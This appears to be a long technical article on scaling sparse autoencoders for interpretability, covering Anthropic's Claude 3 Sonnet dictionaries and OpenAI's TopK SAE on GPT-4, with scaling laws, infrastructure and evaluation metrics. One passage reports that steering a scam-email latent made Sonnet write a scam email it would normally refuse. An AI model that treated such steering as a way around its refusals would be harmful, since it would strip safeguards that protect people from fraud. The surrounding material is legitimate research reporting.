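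On average, fewer than 300 latents in each dictionary were active on a token. In the largest dictionary, that is less than one in 39,000 of the live latents. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Sonnet's activations were harder to reconstruct than a small model's. In Anthropic's April notes, an SAE with 131,072 latents on a four-layer model, trained with the same penalty constant, had a normalised error of only 16% and used about 33 latents per token.

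### Scaling laws for SAEs

Training the largest SAE took too much compute to tune it by trial and error, so the team tuned small ones and extrapolated. Each training step compares a batch of activations with every latent, so the compute $C$ is roughly proportional to $N \times T$, where $N$ is the number of latents and $T$ is the number of training steps. Training uses each activation only once, so $T$ also determines how much data the SAE needs.

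Anthropic's researchers first worked out the method on the four-layer model and then repeated it on Sonnet. They trained SAEs with many combinations of $N$ and $T$, kept the other settings fixed, and looked for the combination with the lowest loss at each compute budget. The lowest achievable loss fell roughly as a power law in compute, meaning that each doubling of compute reduced it by about the same percentage. The best values of $N$ and $T$ also followed power laws:

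$$N^{*} \propto C^{a}, \qquad T^{*} \propto C^{b}, \qquad a + b = 1$$

The exponents add up to one because compute is proportional to the product of $N$ and $T$. The best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps, so $a$ is larger than $b$. If $a$ were 0.55, for example, the best use of 100 times the compute would be to train about 12.6 times as many latents for 7.9 times as many steps. The best learning rate also fell as a power law. The team extrapolated that trend to its large runs and then tried a narrow range of rates around the prediction.

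Language-model researchers use scaling laws to minimise a loss they care about, but for SAE researchers the loss is only a proxy for interpretability. Anthropic's team found that dictionaries with a low loss tended to be interpretable, but warned that this might not hold at large sizes. The April notes also describe cases where halving the number of latents and training for twice as long, which uses the same compute, changed both parts of the loss by less than 1% but reduced L0 by 30%. Dictionaries with nearly the same loss can therefore differ considerably in sparsity.

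Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, offer an explanation for the power law. In the simplest version of their model, each feature is either present or absent, and the $i$-th most common one is present on a fraction $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ of tokens. A feature without a latent adds 1 to the loss whenever it appears. A feature with a latent adds only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$, which is smaller. The best use of $N$ latents is then to cover the $N$ most common features, and the loss that further latents could still remove is:

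$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{i>N} p_i \;\propto\; N^{-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha$ = 0.5, four times as many latents would halve this remaining loss. Michaud and colleagues assume for convenience that features are perpendicular, which can't be true of a network that relies on superposition. Still, their scaling model gives a reason to expect smooth improvement with no natural stopping point, because there is always a slightly rarer feature left to cover.

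### How big the largest SAE was

Anthropic doesn't disclose the width of Sonnet's residual stream. The table assumes 4,096 numbers per token, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta. It also assumes 40 billion training activations, five times as many as Bricken and colleagues used for the one-layer model. Sonnet's residual stream is probably wider than 4,096, so the real figures were probably larger.

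| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 × 4,096 × 33,554,432 | 2.75 × 10¹¹ |
| Memory during training | 16 bytes per weight | 4.4 terabytes |
| Stored activations | 40 billion × 4,096 × 2 bytes | 330 terabytes |
| Arithmetic | 6 operations per weight per activation | 6.6 × 10²² operations |

The 16 bytes hold the weight, its gradient and the two running averages that the Adam optimiser keeps, at four bytes each. A typical accelerator card of the time had 80 gigabytes of memory, so fitting this SAE would take at least 55 cards.

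### Splitting the SAE across cards

Large language models are often split by layer across GPUs, with each GPU running a few layers and passing its output to the next. Gao and colleagues note that an SAE has too few layers for this. The alternative is tensor parallelism, which splits each matrix across GPUs. Adly Templeton built this for Anthropic's SAEs.

The natural way to split an SAE is by latent. With 64 cards, each card would store the encoder and decoder weights of 524,288 latents, which take up about 69 gigabytes. One training step then works as follows:

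1. Every card receives the same batch of activations.
2. Each card calculates the values of its own latents and multiplies them by its own decoder directions, which gives a partial reconstruction.
3. The cards add their partial reconstructions together to get $\hat{x}$.
4. Each card uses the error $x - \hat{x}$ to update its own latents.

The cards only have to exchange the partial reconstructions, which contain 4,096 numbers per activation regardless of the number of latents. Adding cards therefore makes room for a larger dictionary without much more communication per card. The amount of computation still grows with the number of latents, since every activation has to pass through the whole encoder.

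### Storing, shuffling and streaming activations

The text of 40 billion tokens would take up only 80 gigabytes at two bytes per token. *Llama Scope* (2024), which describes SAEs trained on Llama-3.1-8B, calculates that the activations at one layer take up 4,096 times as much space as the text. *Llama Scope* avoids storing them all by using a buffer. The language model fills the buffer with activations, the SAE trains on these in random order, and the language model refills the buffer once half of it is used up.

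Templeton and colleagues saved their activations before training their SAEs. This takes a lot of disk space, but the language model has to process the text only once, no matter how many SAEs are trained. Google DeepMind did the same for its open SAEs. According to *Gemma Scope* (2024), 8 billion activations from one layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model take up about 100 tebibytes at four bytes per number, but storing them is still cheaper than regenerating them for every SAE. Anthropic trained three dictionaries and ran many scaling experiments, so saving activations probably made sense there too.

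Saved activations have to be shuffled, because neighbouring tokens in a passage have related activations and an unshuffled batch would cover only a few topics. A dataset of 330 terabytes doesn't fit in any machine's memory, so it can't be shuffled all at once. One standard solution takes two passes. In the first, many machines read the data in order and write each activation to one of 10,000 files, chosen at random. Each file ends up with about 33 gigabytes, which fits in memory, so in the second pass a machine loads one file at a time, shuffles it and writes it back. The two passes read and write about 1.3 petabytes in total. At one gigabyte per second per machine, this would take one machine 15 days and 100 machines less than four hours.

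Jonathan Marcus built Anthropic's version with help from Tom Conerly. Strad's *4 lessons from anthropic on scaling interpretability* summarises a recorded discussion in which the team described shuffling as a growing bottleneck that it eventually stopped to redesign. This second-hand account mentions petabytes of data, which is consistent with the real figures being larger than those in the table. It is hard to say how much shuffling improved the dictionaries, since Arthur Conmy's much smaller runs had done well without it.

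The activations then have to reach the SAE fast enough to keep the cards busy. Reading 330 terabytes in a week means reading about 540 megabytes per second continuously. *Gemma Scope* reports that one SAE on the 9-billion-parameter model required more than a gibibyte per second. Google DeepMind let several training jobs share one buffer and had several servers read different parts of the data at once. At Anthropic, Conerly and Templeton optimised the streaming.

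These stages have to run in order. A cluster collects activations, shuffles them and trains an SAE on them, then calculates metrics, finds example texts and generates labels for millions of latents. A sweep over sizes and learning rates repeats much of this many times. Anthropic's team built an orchestration framework that starts each job once its inputs are ready, can run selected parts of the sequence, and displays progress on a web page. The framework affects how many experiments a small team can run in a month, though it doesn't change what an SAE can learn. The team's algorithmic improvements came out of many such experiments.

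In 2022, Elhage and colleagues expected dictionary learning at this scale to be unlike the distributed training that AI companies already knew how to do. But Anthropic wrote in its public summary of the Sonnet work that its experience training language models carried over. The choice of algorithm probably explains the difference. An SAE is a neural network trained by gradient descent, so a company that trains language models already has most of the tools, whereas classical dictionary learning would have needed different ones.

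### Who did the work

The paper has 26 authors. In its contributions statement, the paragraph on infrastructure for scaling lists ten tasks, including tensor parallelism, collecting more activations, shuffling, streaming, responding to test failures and cleaning up the code. The shorter paragraph on machine learning credits Trenton Bricken with proposing the new sparsity penalty, which it calls one of the bigger improvements, and Jack Lindsey, Tom Conerly and Tom Henighan with the scaling laws. It also credits Conerly with arguing for a standard set of baseline runs, which the team repeated regularly to catch changes that made things worse.

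The statement is good evidence that the project needed a lot of software engineering, but it doesn't list hours, so it can't show that engineering took most of the time. Engineering is also easier to divide into named tasks than thinking about what to try next. The list leaves out the work of the teams that trained Sonnet and ran the computing cluster, who are thanked in the acknowledgements.

It is also hard to sort the authors into engineers and scientists. Templeton and Conerly, the two core contributors, are listed under orchestration, infrastructure and machine learning, and both found and fixed bugs in the learning code. Fixing a bug that affects the loss is engineering work that also improves training, so the statement can't be used to separate the two.

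### What the latents responded to

The best-known latent fires most strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in English, Japanese, Russian, Greek and other languages. It also fires on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained no images. When the team set the latent to ten times its highest observed value, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge.

Another latent fires on errors in code. It responds to misspelt variable names in Python, C and Scheme, and to division by zero, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. Forcing it to a high value made Sonnet report an error in correct code, while a strongly negative value made Sonnet predict the output that faulty code would have given without the bug. A third latent, more abstract than anything the team had found in the one-layer model, fires on functions that perform addition, including functions that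 only call another function that adds.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an outside reader's notes, objects to naming latents after their strongest examples, because most of the text that activates the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's largest model at the time, rate about 1,000 of this latent's activations, and they accept that weak activations are less specific, with many occurring on text about other bridges or other sights in San Francisco. They reply that strong activations affect the model most, and those almost all match the name. Both points seem right. The name is a good guide to what happens when someone turns the latent up, but a detector that went off whenever the latent was above zero would mostly give false alarms.

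The latents were not just copies of neurons. In the smallest dictionary, 82% of a random sample of latents had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. In an automated comparison of 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, the latents were also much easier to explain on average.

The steering experiments show that individual latents affect behaviour, but they don't show that Sonnet could work from the latents alone. To change a latent, the team splits the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the remaining error, alters the latent in the reconstruction, and adds the error back unchanged. The model therefore keeps all the information that the SAE failed to capture.

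The team also tried steering with the difference between the average activation on a few relevant texts and the average on a few unrelated ones. This much simpler method worked in two of the seven test cases, while steering with latents worked in all seven. However, the team had picked the cases because latents worked in them, so the comparison favours latents. Templeton and colleagues add that the simpler method might do as well or better with more examples.

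Some latents concern possible dangers, such as deception, flattery, scam emails and biological weapons. Forcing the scam-email latent on made Sonnet write a scam email that it would normally refuse to produce. Templeton and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from these latents. A model trained on very varied text should have features for lies and treachery, because the text describes them, and they don't claim that the latents are useful for safety yet.

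With millions of latents, the relevant ones are hard to find. To name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, Sonnet has to connect Bryant to California and California to Sacramento. A latent for California was active and affected the answer, but it ranked only 97th by activation strength. The team found such latents by using gradients to estimate how much each one contributed to the output. In two examples, these estimates had a correlation of about 0.8 with the effect of removing the latents, compared with only about 0.12 for activation strength. The team calls the basketball example somewhat cherry-picked, and it found no interesting intermediate steps for some other prompts.

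### Feature splitting

The smallest dictionary has one latent for San Francisco, the middle one has two and the largest has eleven. This feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues had seen with base64, also occurs in a production model.

Over the same range, the number of live latents also grew about elevenfold, so the San Francisco latents multiplied at about the same rate as the whole dictionary. The two larger dictionaries also have a group of latents about earthquakes with no counterpart among the nearby latents in the smallest one. Extra latents can therefore describe a known topic in more detail or cover a new one, and these examples don't show which is more common.

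An SAE can lower its loss by representing a common feature more finely instead of covering new topics. Michaud and colleagues consider feature manifolds, which are features that vary along a curve or surface rather than along a single direction. When they trained SAEs on points around a circle, four latents were enough to cover it, but the loss kept falling slightly as they added more, with each latent firing on a shorter arc. Covering a common manifold this finely can come at the expense of rarer features.

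To see when this would happen, suppose that $n$ latents reduce the loss on a manifold in proportion to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the exponent for how quickly features become rare, the number of features found keeps pace with the number of latents. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as:

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

In the worst case that Michaud and colleagues simulated, the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were simple. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because it used most of its latents to represent the manifold.

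The researchers don't know whether real SAEs behave this way. The best evidence against it comes from artificial features that vary in strength as well as position, as features in language models seem to. On these, SAEs stopped benefiting from more latents after about two per dimension, or about four for a circle. San Francisco also fits the theory poorly, since a city's landmarks, districts and phone numbers are separate things, and a person might well want separate latents for them.

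### Which concepts get a latent

Sonnet can list every London borough when asked, and can name dozens of streets in many of them, but the team found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary. To test whether a concept had a latent, the team gave Sonnet a short phrase naming the concept and took the five most active latents on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether any explanation was specific to the concept. A latent explained as "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" did not count as a latent for Feynman, but one explained as "especially Richard Feynman" barely did.

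The 60% is only approximate because the test would miss a latent that ranked sixth or had a poor explanation. A missing latent also doesn't mean the SAE has lost the information. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a latent for large non-capital cities and a latent for New York state could together identify New York City.

The team then asked what decides whether a concept gets a latent. It took between 100 and 200 single-word concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each word occurs in text similar to the SAE's training data. Common concepts nearly always had a latent and rare ones nearly always lacked one. The frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance was similar across the categories, and it moved with the size of the dictionary:

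$$\text{threshold frequency} \approx \frac{1}{\text{number of live latents}}$$

The measured thresholds were slightly lower than this. The largest dictionary, with 11.7 million live latents, had a 50% chance of including a concept that occurs slightly less than once per 11.7 million tokens. When the team rescaled frequency by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

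Templeton and colleagues speculate that this is connected with Zipf's law, under which the $n$-th most common item in a collection is about $1/n$ times as common as the first. If SAEs cover concepts in order of frequency, an SAE with ten times as many latents should reach concepts ten times as rare. The model of Michaud and colleagues predicts the same order.

The rule is the closest the paper comes to measuring the benefit of a larger dictionary, and it depends on the number of live latents rather than the total. If all 33.6 million latents in the largest dictionary had stayed alive, the threshold would have been nearly three times lower, assuming the SAE also had enough data to learn the rarer concepts. By this measure, a training fix that prevented dead latents would have helped as much as almost tripling the dictionary's size.

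The evidence covers only three dictionaries on one layer, and only concepts with unambiguous one-word names. Even then, word counts include some unrelated uses, such as "lead" as a verb or a noun that doesn't mean the metal. Because the SAEs' training text was very similar to Sonnet's, the experiment can't separate the effect of a concept's frequency in one from its frequency in the other. If a concept is rare in Sonnet's training data, Sonnet itself may represent it weakly, and showing the SAE more examples would then help less than the rule suggests.

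### The cost of finding every feature

Templeton and colleagues think they are probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Sonnet, even in the one layer they studied. They have no estimate of the total and aren't sure that "all the features" is the right way to think about it. But they expect that finding every feature in every layer with their method would take much more compute than training Sonnet did.

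By the frequency rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live latents. If learning each feature takes a fixed number of examples, the amount of training data must also grow in proportion to the number of latents. Compute is proportional to latents times data, so it grows with the square of the number of latents.

In the worked example, going from 11.7 million live latents to a billion means 85 times as many latents and 85 times as much data, which is about 7,300 times the compute. That comes to roughly 4.8 × 10²⁶ operations if the share of dead latents stays the same, and the stored activations would take up about 28 petabytes. Training a language model with 8 billion parameters, about right for the assumed width, on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ operations. The SAE for one layer would therefore take more than 600 times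 as much compute as the model. The exact ratio depends on the assumptions, but the SAE would still take more compute than the model if they changed moderately. Better software wouldn't close the gap either. Gao and colleagues calculate that skipping the arithmetic for inactive latents can save at most a factor of six, because the encoder still has to calculate a value for every latent.

The square law doesn't quite agree with the team's scaling laws, in which the best number of training steps grew more slowly than the number of latents. They differ because the scaling laws minimise the loss, and learning a very rare feature barely reduces it. A team that wanted an SAE to learn rare concepts would have to train it for longer than the scaling laws indicate. This may also partly explain why so many latents in the largest dictionary were dead, since the team had used the scaling laws to choose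 how long to train it.

Templeton and colleagues conclude that the field needs much more efficient algorithms, and they suggest two directions. One is to make each latent cheaper, for example with a mixture of experts, in which each activation passes through only a small part of the encoder. The other is to learn rare features from less data. Ordinary SAEs use only the activations and ignore how the model uses them. Anthropic's April notes propose adding this information to the loss through the gradient $\nabla L_{\text{LM}}$, which measures how the language model's own loss responds to small changes:

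$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1 + \alpha\,\lVert z \odot \nabla_{z}L_{\text{LM}}\rVert_1 + \beta\,\big|(x-\hat{x})\cdot\nabla_{x}L_{\text{LM}}\big|$$

The researcher picks the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The third term multiplies each latent's activation by its gradient to estimate the latent's effect on the model's loss. It favours dictionaries in which few latents have an effect on any one token. The last term penalises reconstruction errors that affect the model's predictions. In a brief trial on a one-layer model, the resulting latents looked about as good as ordinary ones. The researchers did not consider this conclusive, and a one-layer model was also a poor test of savings on very rare features.

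## GPT-4: 16 million latents, June 2024

On 6 June 2024, weeks after the Sonnet paper, OpenAI announced an SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4. Gao and colleagues trained it on activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through the model, using 40 billion tokens. They expected that layer to contain many features without being specialised for predicting the next token. They also trained many smaller SAEs on GPT-4, on smaller models of the same design, and on GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 numbers per token. Most of the paper's detailed evidence comes from these smaller SAEs.

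The main change from Anthropic's recipe was to drop the L1 penalty, partly because it makes latent activations too small, a problem called shrinkage.

### Shrinkage

Suppose a feature is present with strength $g$, and one latent has exactly the right direction for it. If the latent's activation is $z$, the loss is:

$$\mathcal{L} = (g - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

The best value is where the slope, $-2(g - z) + \lambda$, equals zero:

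$$z = g - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

With $\lambda$ = 0.5, a feature of strength 2 gets an activation of 1.75, one of strength 0.5 gets 0.25, and one of strength 0.25 or less gets 0. The penalty lowers each activation by 0.25, stopping at zero, so weak features lose the largest share of their strength.

This calculation comes from *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, a 2024 post by Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey. In five of the six layers of Pythia-70M, their SAEs' reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the original activations. They froze the encoder, so that the same latents fired as before, and retrained the rest of the SAE without the penalty. This reduced the reconstruction error by 9% and the increase in the model's perplexity by 24%. The one-latent calculation predicts that a feature's frequency makes no difference, but they found that frequently active latents needed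 more correction than rare ones.

### Keeping the k largest latents

TopK keeps only the $k$ largest latents, so the loss is just the reconstruction error:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

In the earlier example with three directions and the activation (2, 0.3), the ReLU encoder activated one latent at 1.5 and had a squared error of 0.34. TopK with $k$ = 1 calculates the values 2, 0.3 and −1.44 and keeps only the 2, so it also uses one latent, but its squared error is 0.3² = 0.09. A ReLU encoder relies on a negative bias to keep weakly matching latents off, and that bias also lowers the activations of the latents that should fire. TopK turns latents off by ranking them, so it hardly needs the bias. When Gao and colleagues removed the encoder bias, training was slightly slower but the final error did not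 change.

TopK also makes experiments easier to run because the researcher chooses L0 in advance. For the ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 small, the team had to try five penalty constants and four learning rates, and learned each SAE's L0 only after training.

To check that TopK prevents shrinkage, the team took trained SAEs, held their decoders and choice of active latents fixed, and searched for the activations that minimised the error. In ReLU SAEs, the best activations were larger on average than the encoder's, as expected from shrinkage. In TopK SAEs, the differences were smaller, and the best activations were neither larger nor smaller on average. ReLU SAEs were still worse than TopK ones even with their activations corrected, so the rest of TopK's advantage must come from better directions or a better choice of latents.

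Gao and colleagues acknowledge that using exactly $k$ latents on every token is probably wasteful, because some tokens need more than others. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* later applied the limit to a whole batch instead of each token, which gave better reconstructions on GPT-2 small and Google's Gemma 2 2B.

TopK SAEs also overfit to the $k$ used in training. Gao and colleagues reported in the original version of their paper that keeping slightly more than $k$ latents after training reduces the error, but keeping many more increases it substantially. Adding a second loss term that uses $4k$ latents and has one-eighth the weight of the first fixed this but made reconstruction at $k$ slightly worse. In replies to readers, they recommended training a separate SAE for each value of $k$.

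Some of TopK's benefit is available without training with it. At a given sparsity, training a ReLU SAE with a weak penalty and applying TopK afterwards sometimes worked better than training with a stronger penalty.

### The k-sparse autoencoder of 2013

Makhzani and Frey introduced TopK in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) to learn features for classifying images. They used 1,000 hidden units for handwritten digits and 4,000 for pictures of toys, and trained on a single graphics card. On the digits, a simple classifier using the hidden units had an error rate of 1.35% at $k$ = 25, compared with 1.6% for the best rival autoencoder.

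Makhzani and Frey's paper already describes dead units. When $k$ was as low as 15, the autoencoder quickly assigned a few units to each group of images, and training never adjusted the others. They solved this by starting at $k = 100$ and lowering it steadily over the first half of training. Anthropic's 2024 penalty warm-up also starts with weak sparsity and tightens it.

They also proved when one matrix multiplication is enough to find the right latents. Let $\mu$ be the largest dot product, ignoring sign, between any two dictionary directions of length one. If the $k$ true features have strengths from $z_1$ (largest) down to $z_k$ (smallest), TopK is certain to pick the right ones when:

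$$k\mu \le \frac{z_k}{2z_1}$$

With 32 equally strong features, the guarantee requires $\mu$ to be at most 1/64. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a dot product of about 1/64, and the most similar pair among millions has a much larger one. The guarantee therefore almost certainly does not cover a dictionary like GPT-4's. TopK can still work well without it, though, because the guarantee describes the worst case.

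OpenAI's revival of TopK is best described as borrowing a method to fix a training problem. The researchers were still looking for sparse combinations of directions. A direct limit on the number of active latents was already the central idea of the 2013 paper, though there is some case for calling its use here an idea too, because it replaced an indirect penalty. OpenAI's contribution was to recognise that an old method solved a current problem and to make it work with about 4,000 times as many hidden units.

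Shrinkage would probably have been solved anyway. Wright and Sharkey had already published a partial remedy, and Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind had developed Gated SAEs, which select the active latents and estimate their strength separately.

### TopK against the alternatives

Gao and colleagues compared TopK with ReLU, Gated SAEs and ProLU, which sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. They plotted the gains as curves without summarizing them in a single number.

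| Comparison | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error with 32,768 latents | Not specified | TopK beats ReLU and ProLU and is about level with Gated |
| Fall in error as the dictionary grows, at L0 = 128 | Not specified | Steeper for TopK than for ReLU |
| Harm to the model's predictions, with 131,072 latents | GPT-2 small | Least with TopK at a given L0 |
| Harm to predictions at equal reconstruction error, L0 = 128 | GPT-2 small | Least with TopK |
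| Harm to predictions at equal reconstruction error, L0 = 128 | GPT-4 | Least with TopK, but the team is "less confident about these runs" |

TopK's error falls more steeply than ReLU's as the dictionary grows, so its lead is greatest in large dictionaries. The comparison with Gated SAEs is closer, and the case for choosing TopK over them rests more on its simplicity and its effect on predictions. The alternatives can't be set to exactly 128 active latents, so the team estimated their results at that level from nearby runs.

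Gao and colleagues chose TopK based on small-scale experiments rather than the GPT-4 comparison. In replies to readers, they wrote that TopK had consistently beaten every alternative they tried at small scale. They had also worked out how to scale the training settings, so they were "decently confident" by the time they started the largest run.

### The fitted scaling laws

The team measured error on a scale where 0 is perfect reconstruction and 1 is the error from always guessing the average activation. It first looked for the lowest error at each compute budget, a method it took from Anthropic. For GPT-4 the result was:

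$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

$C$ is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. More compute reduces the second term, while 0.09 is the irreducible error. The formula gives 0.09 + 0.056 × 3.19 ≈ 0.27 at one millionth of GPT-4's compute and 0.09 + 0.056 × 2.17 ≈ 0.21 at one ten-thousandth. Halving the second term takes about 3,800 times as much compute.

Gao and colleagues call this approach "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs. A dictionary with more latents has an easier reconstruction task, so its lower error does not prove that its latents are better.

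They therefore also trained SAEs until the error stopped improving and fitted a law for the number of latents $n$ and active latents $k$:

$$L(n,k) = \exp(\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n) + \exp(\zeta + \eta \ln k)$$

With their constants for GPT-4, this is approximately:

$$L(n,k) \approx 0.61\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-(0.017 + 0.042\ln k)} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085}$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and it shrinks faster when more latents are active. Doubling $n$ removes 11% of it at $k$ = 32 and 14% at $k$ = 128. The second term is the error that would remain with unlimited latents. It does not depend on $n$, and it falls slowly as $k$ rises.

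| Latents | $k$ | First term | Irreducible term | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 32 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 16,777,216 | 32 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 16,777,216 | 128 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

At $k$ = 32, the law predicts that a dictionary 128 times larger will reduce the error from 0.42 to 0.30, and two-thirds of the remaining error is irreducible. The rows for 16.8 million latents extrapolate well beyond the size of most dictionaries used in the fit. They also assume full training, but the team could not fully train its largest SAE. The law fails when $k$ approaches the width of the residual stream, because reconstruction then becomes trivial.

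Including the irreducible term, as Alec Radford suggested, made the formulas fit much better. The researchers had not expected to need it, because a large enough SAE can reconstruct any activation, whereas a language model's loss can never reach zero because text is partly unpredictable. They hypothesize that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, possibly including pure noise. When they trained SAEs on random 768-dimensional data, the error fell roughly as $n^{-0.04}$, compared with about $n^{-0.26}$ for GPT-2 small. Doubling the dictionary therefore removed about 3% of the error on random data and 16% on real activations.

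The "irreducible" loss may therefore just be falling too slowly to notice over the sizes tested. The two GPT-4 formulas also disagree on its value. The compute law gives 0.09, while the other formula gives at least 0.157 for every $k$ up to 512, so neither fit seems to determine it reliably.

The number of training tokens that GPT-4 SAEs needed before they stopped improving grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. By that rule, 128 times as many latents need only 23 times as many tokens, so each latent gets fewer than a fifth as many examples on average. Gao and colleagues point out that this can't continue indefinitely, since the number of tokens each latent learns from would approach zero.

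The activations of larger language models were also harder to reconstruct. Within the GPT-4 family, at $k$ = 32, a larger model needed more latents to reach the same error, and its error fell more slowly as latents were added.

### Sparse kernels, sharding and batch size

Training an SAE in the ordinary way takes six large calculations per step, each covering every latent:

1. The encoder calculates the latents' values.
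2. The decoder rebuilds the activation.
3. The gradient for the decoder weights.
4. The gradient for the latent activations.
5. The gradient for the encoder weights.
6. The gradient for the shared offset $b_{\text{pre}}$.

The encoder has to calculate all 16 million latents to find the largest ones. At $k$ = 32, all but 32 of them are then zero, so the decoder only has to add up 32 directions.

Standard software for graphics cards would still multiply all the zeros, so Gao and colleagues wrote their own kernels, the low-level routines that run on the cards. One multiplies a dense matrix by a matrix of mostly zeros. Another calculates only selected entries of a matrix product, which gives the gradients for just the active latents. For the offset, they summed the gradients over the whole batch before multiplying by the encoder weights, which took one multiplication instead of one per token.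 If the last five calculations take almost no compute, the total falls to about a sixth. The kernels also save memory, and the team used others to combine small operations.

For the largest SAE, the team used 512-way sharding, dividing the latents into 512 groups of about 31,000 each. Sharding is harder with TopK than with ReLU. A ReLU latent fires if its own value is positive, so each GPU can compute its latents' activations independently. With TopK, a latent fires only if it is among the $k$ largest in the entire dictionary, so the GPUs have to exchange and compare candidates before any of them can continue. To limit this traffic, the team capped the number of candidates each group could send.

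The batch size was 131,072 tokens, 16 times what Bricken and colleagues had used. With a larger batch, the GPUs do more work between data exchanges and spend less time waiting for each other. At this batch size, the 40 billion tokens took about 305,000 training steps. On GPT-2 small, SAEs trained with different batch sizes reached about the same final error once the other settings were right, so the larger batch did not seem to reduce accuracy. Batch size did matter when training stopped early to save compute.

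Most of this work does not change what an SAE can learn, but the team could not have trained the largest dictionary without it. In replies to readers, Gao and colleagues called the engineering needed for scaling "a big part of the contribution" of the paper.

### How much of GPT-4 the dictionary preserves

The most direct quality measure is downstream loss, which is how much worse the model predicts text when the SAE's reconstructions replace its activations at one layer. With the 16-million-latent SAE, GPT-4 predicts text as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Yet the same SAE scores 98.2% on the older scale, where 0% is the loss with the activations zeroed and 100% is GPT-4's original loss.

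The two figures are compatible because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much. Suppose a model's loss is normally 2 and rises to 12 when its activations are zero. Avoiding 98.2% of that increase leaves a loss of 2 + 0.018 × 10 = 2.18. Language-model loss falls so slowly with compute that undoing this 9% increase could take many times more compute. The 10% figure is therefore more informative. It covers only one layer, though, so replacing activations at several layers would probably raise the loss further.

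### Features, explanations and effects

Low downstream loss doesn't mean that a person can understand the latents, so the paper uses three other measures. Most of the detailed results are for GPT-2 small.

The first checks for features that a good dictionary ought to contain. The team collected 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising French text, telling positive from negative reviews, and spotting phrases like "social media". For each task, it found the single latent $i$ whose value $z_i$ best predicts the answer $y$, using a simple classifier with a weight $w$ and an offset $b$:

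$$\min_{i,w,b}\; \mathbb{E}\big[-y\log\sigma(wz_i+b) - (1-y)\log(1-\sigma(wz_i+b))\big]$$

Here $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. On GPT-4, the latents scored better than single dimensions of the residual stream, which scored 0.600 (lower is better). Blind guessing on an evenly split task scores 0.69. The 16-million-latent SAE began to develop these features only after about 10 billion tokens. The scores improved throughout training, although the SAE never saw the tasks' labels. Gao and colleagues caution that the measure is noisy and depends on their assumptions about which features are natural.

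The second measures whether a latent has a simple explanation. Earlier automated scores could reward explanations that were too broad. For example, one unit in earlier OpenAI work fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet an explanation that predicted it would fire on every "stop" scored well. The team wanted to measure precision (how often the latent fires when the explanation predicts it) as well as recall (how many of its activations the explanation catches). Doing this with GPT-4 would have taken too much compute, so they used Neuron to Graph, a less compute-intensive method that describes each latent as a set of short word patterns with wildcards. Its explanations of TopK latents had over 1.5 times the recall of its explanations of ReLU latents, and at least 0.9 times the precision.

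When the team ran GPT-2 small on latent activations predicted from these patterns alone, the best result beat a model that looks only at the previous word or word piece, but the patterns left most of what the SAE had captured unexplained.

The third metric measures how many outputs a latent affects. The team removed one latent at a time and recorded the change in the score of every possible next token over 16 positions. An effect spread evenly over all the outputs would count as 100%. Removing a latent affected the equivalent of 10–14% of them, while removing a single dimension of the residual stream affected about 60%.

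| Measure | With more latents | With more active latents |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream loss | Better | Better |
| Known features | Better | Better, then worse |
| Simple explanations | Better | Worse |
| Narrow effects on the output | Better | Better, then worse |

More latents generally improved every measure, but no single value of $k$ was best for all. A higher $k$ made latents harder to describe but their effects narrower. On GPT-2 small, with $k$ = 512, or two-thirds of the residual stream's width, many latents fired on a large share of tokens and were noticeably harder to interpret.

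Gao and colleagues found latents in GPT-4 for complex ideas, including algebraic rings, human imperfection, and the ratification of treaties in several languages. These are selected examples, and the team reports that many randomly chosen activations, especially in GPT-4, still don't fit a single meaning. They also trained on passages of only 64 tokens, which may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

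OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), the company's public summary, suggests that a full map of a leading model's concepts may need billions or trillions of latents. If the fitted law held that far, going from 16.8 million to 16.8 billion latents with $k$ fixed at 32 would reduce the predicted reconstruction error only from 0.30 to 0.23.

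## Open dictionaries from Gemma 2 to a trillion-parameter model

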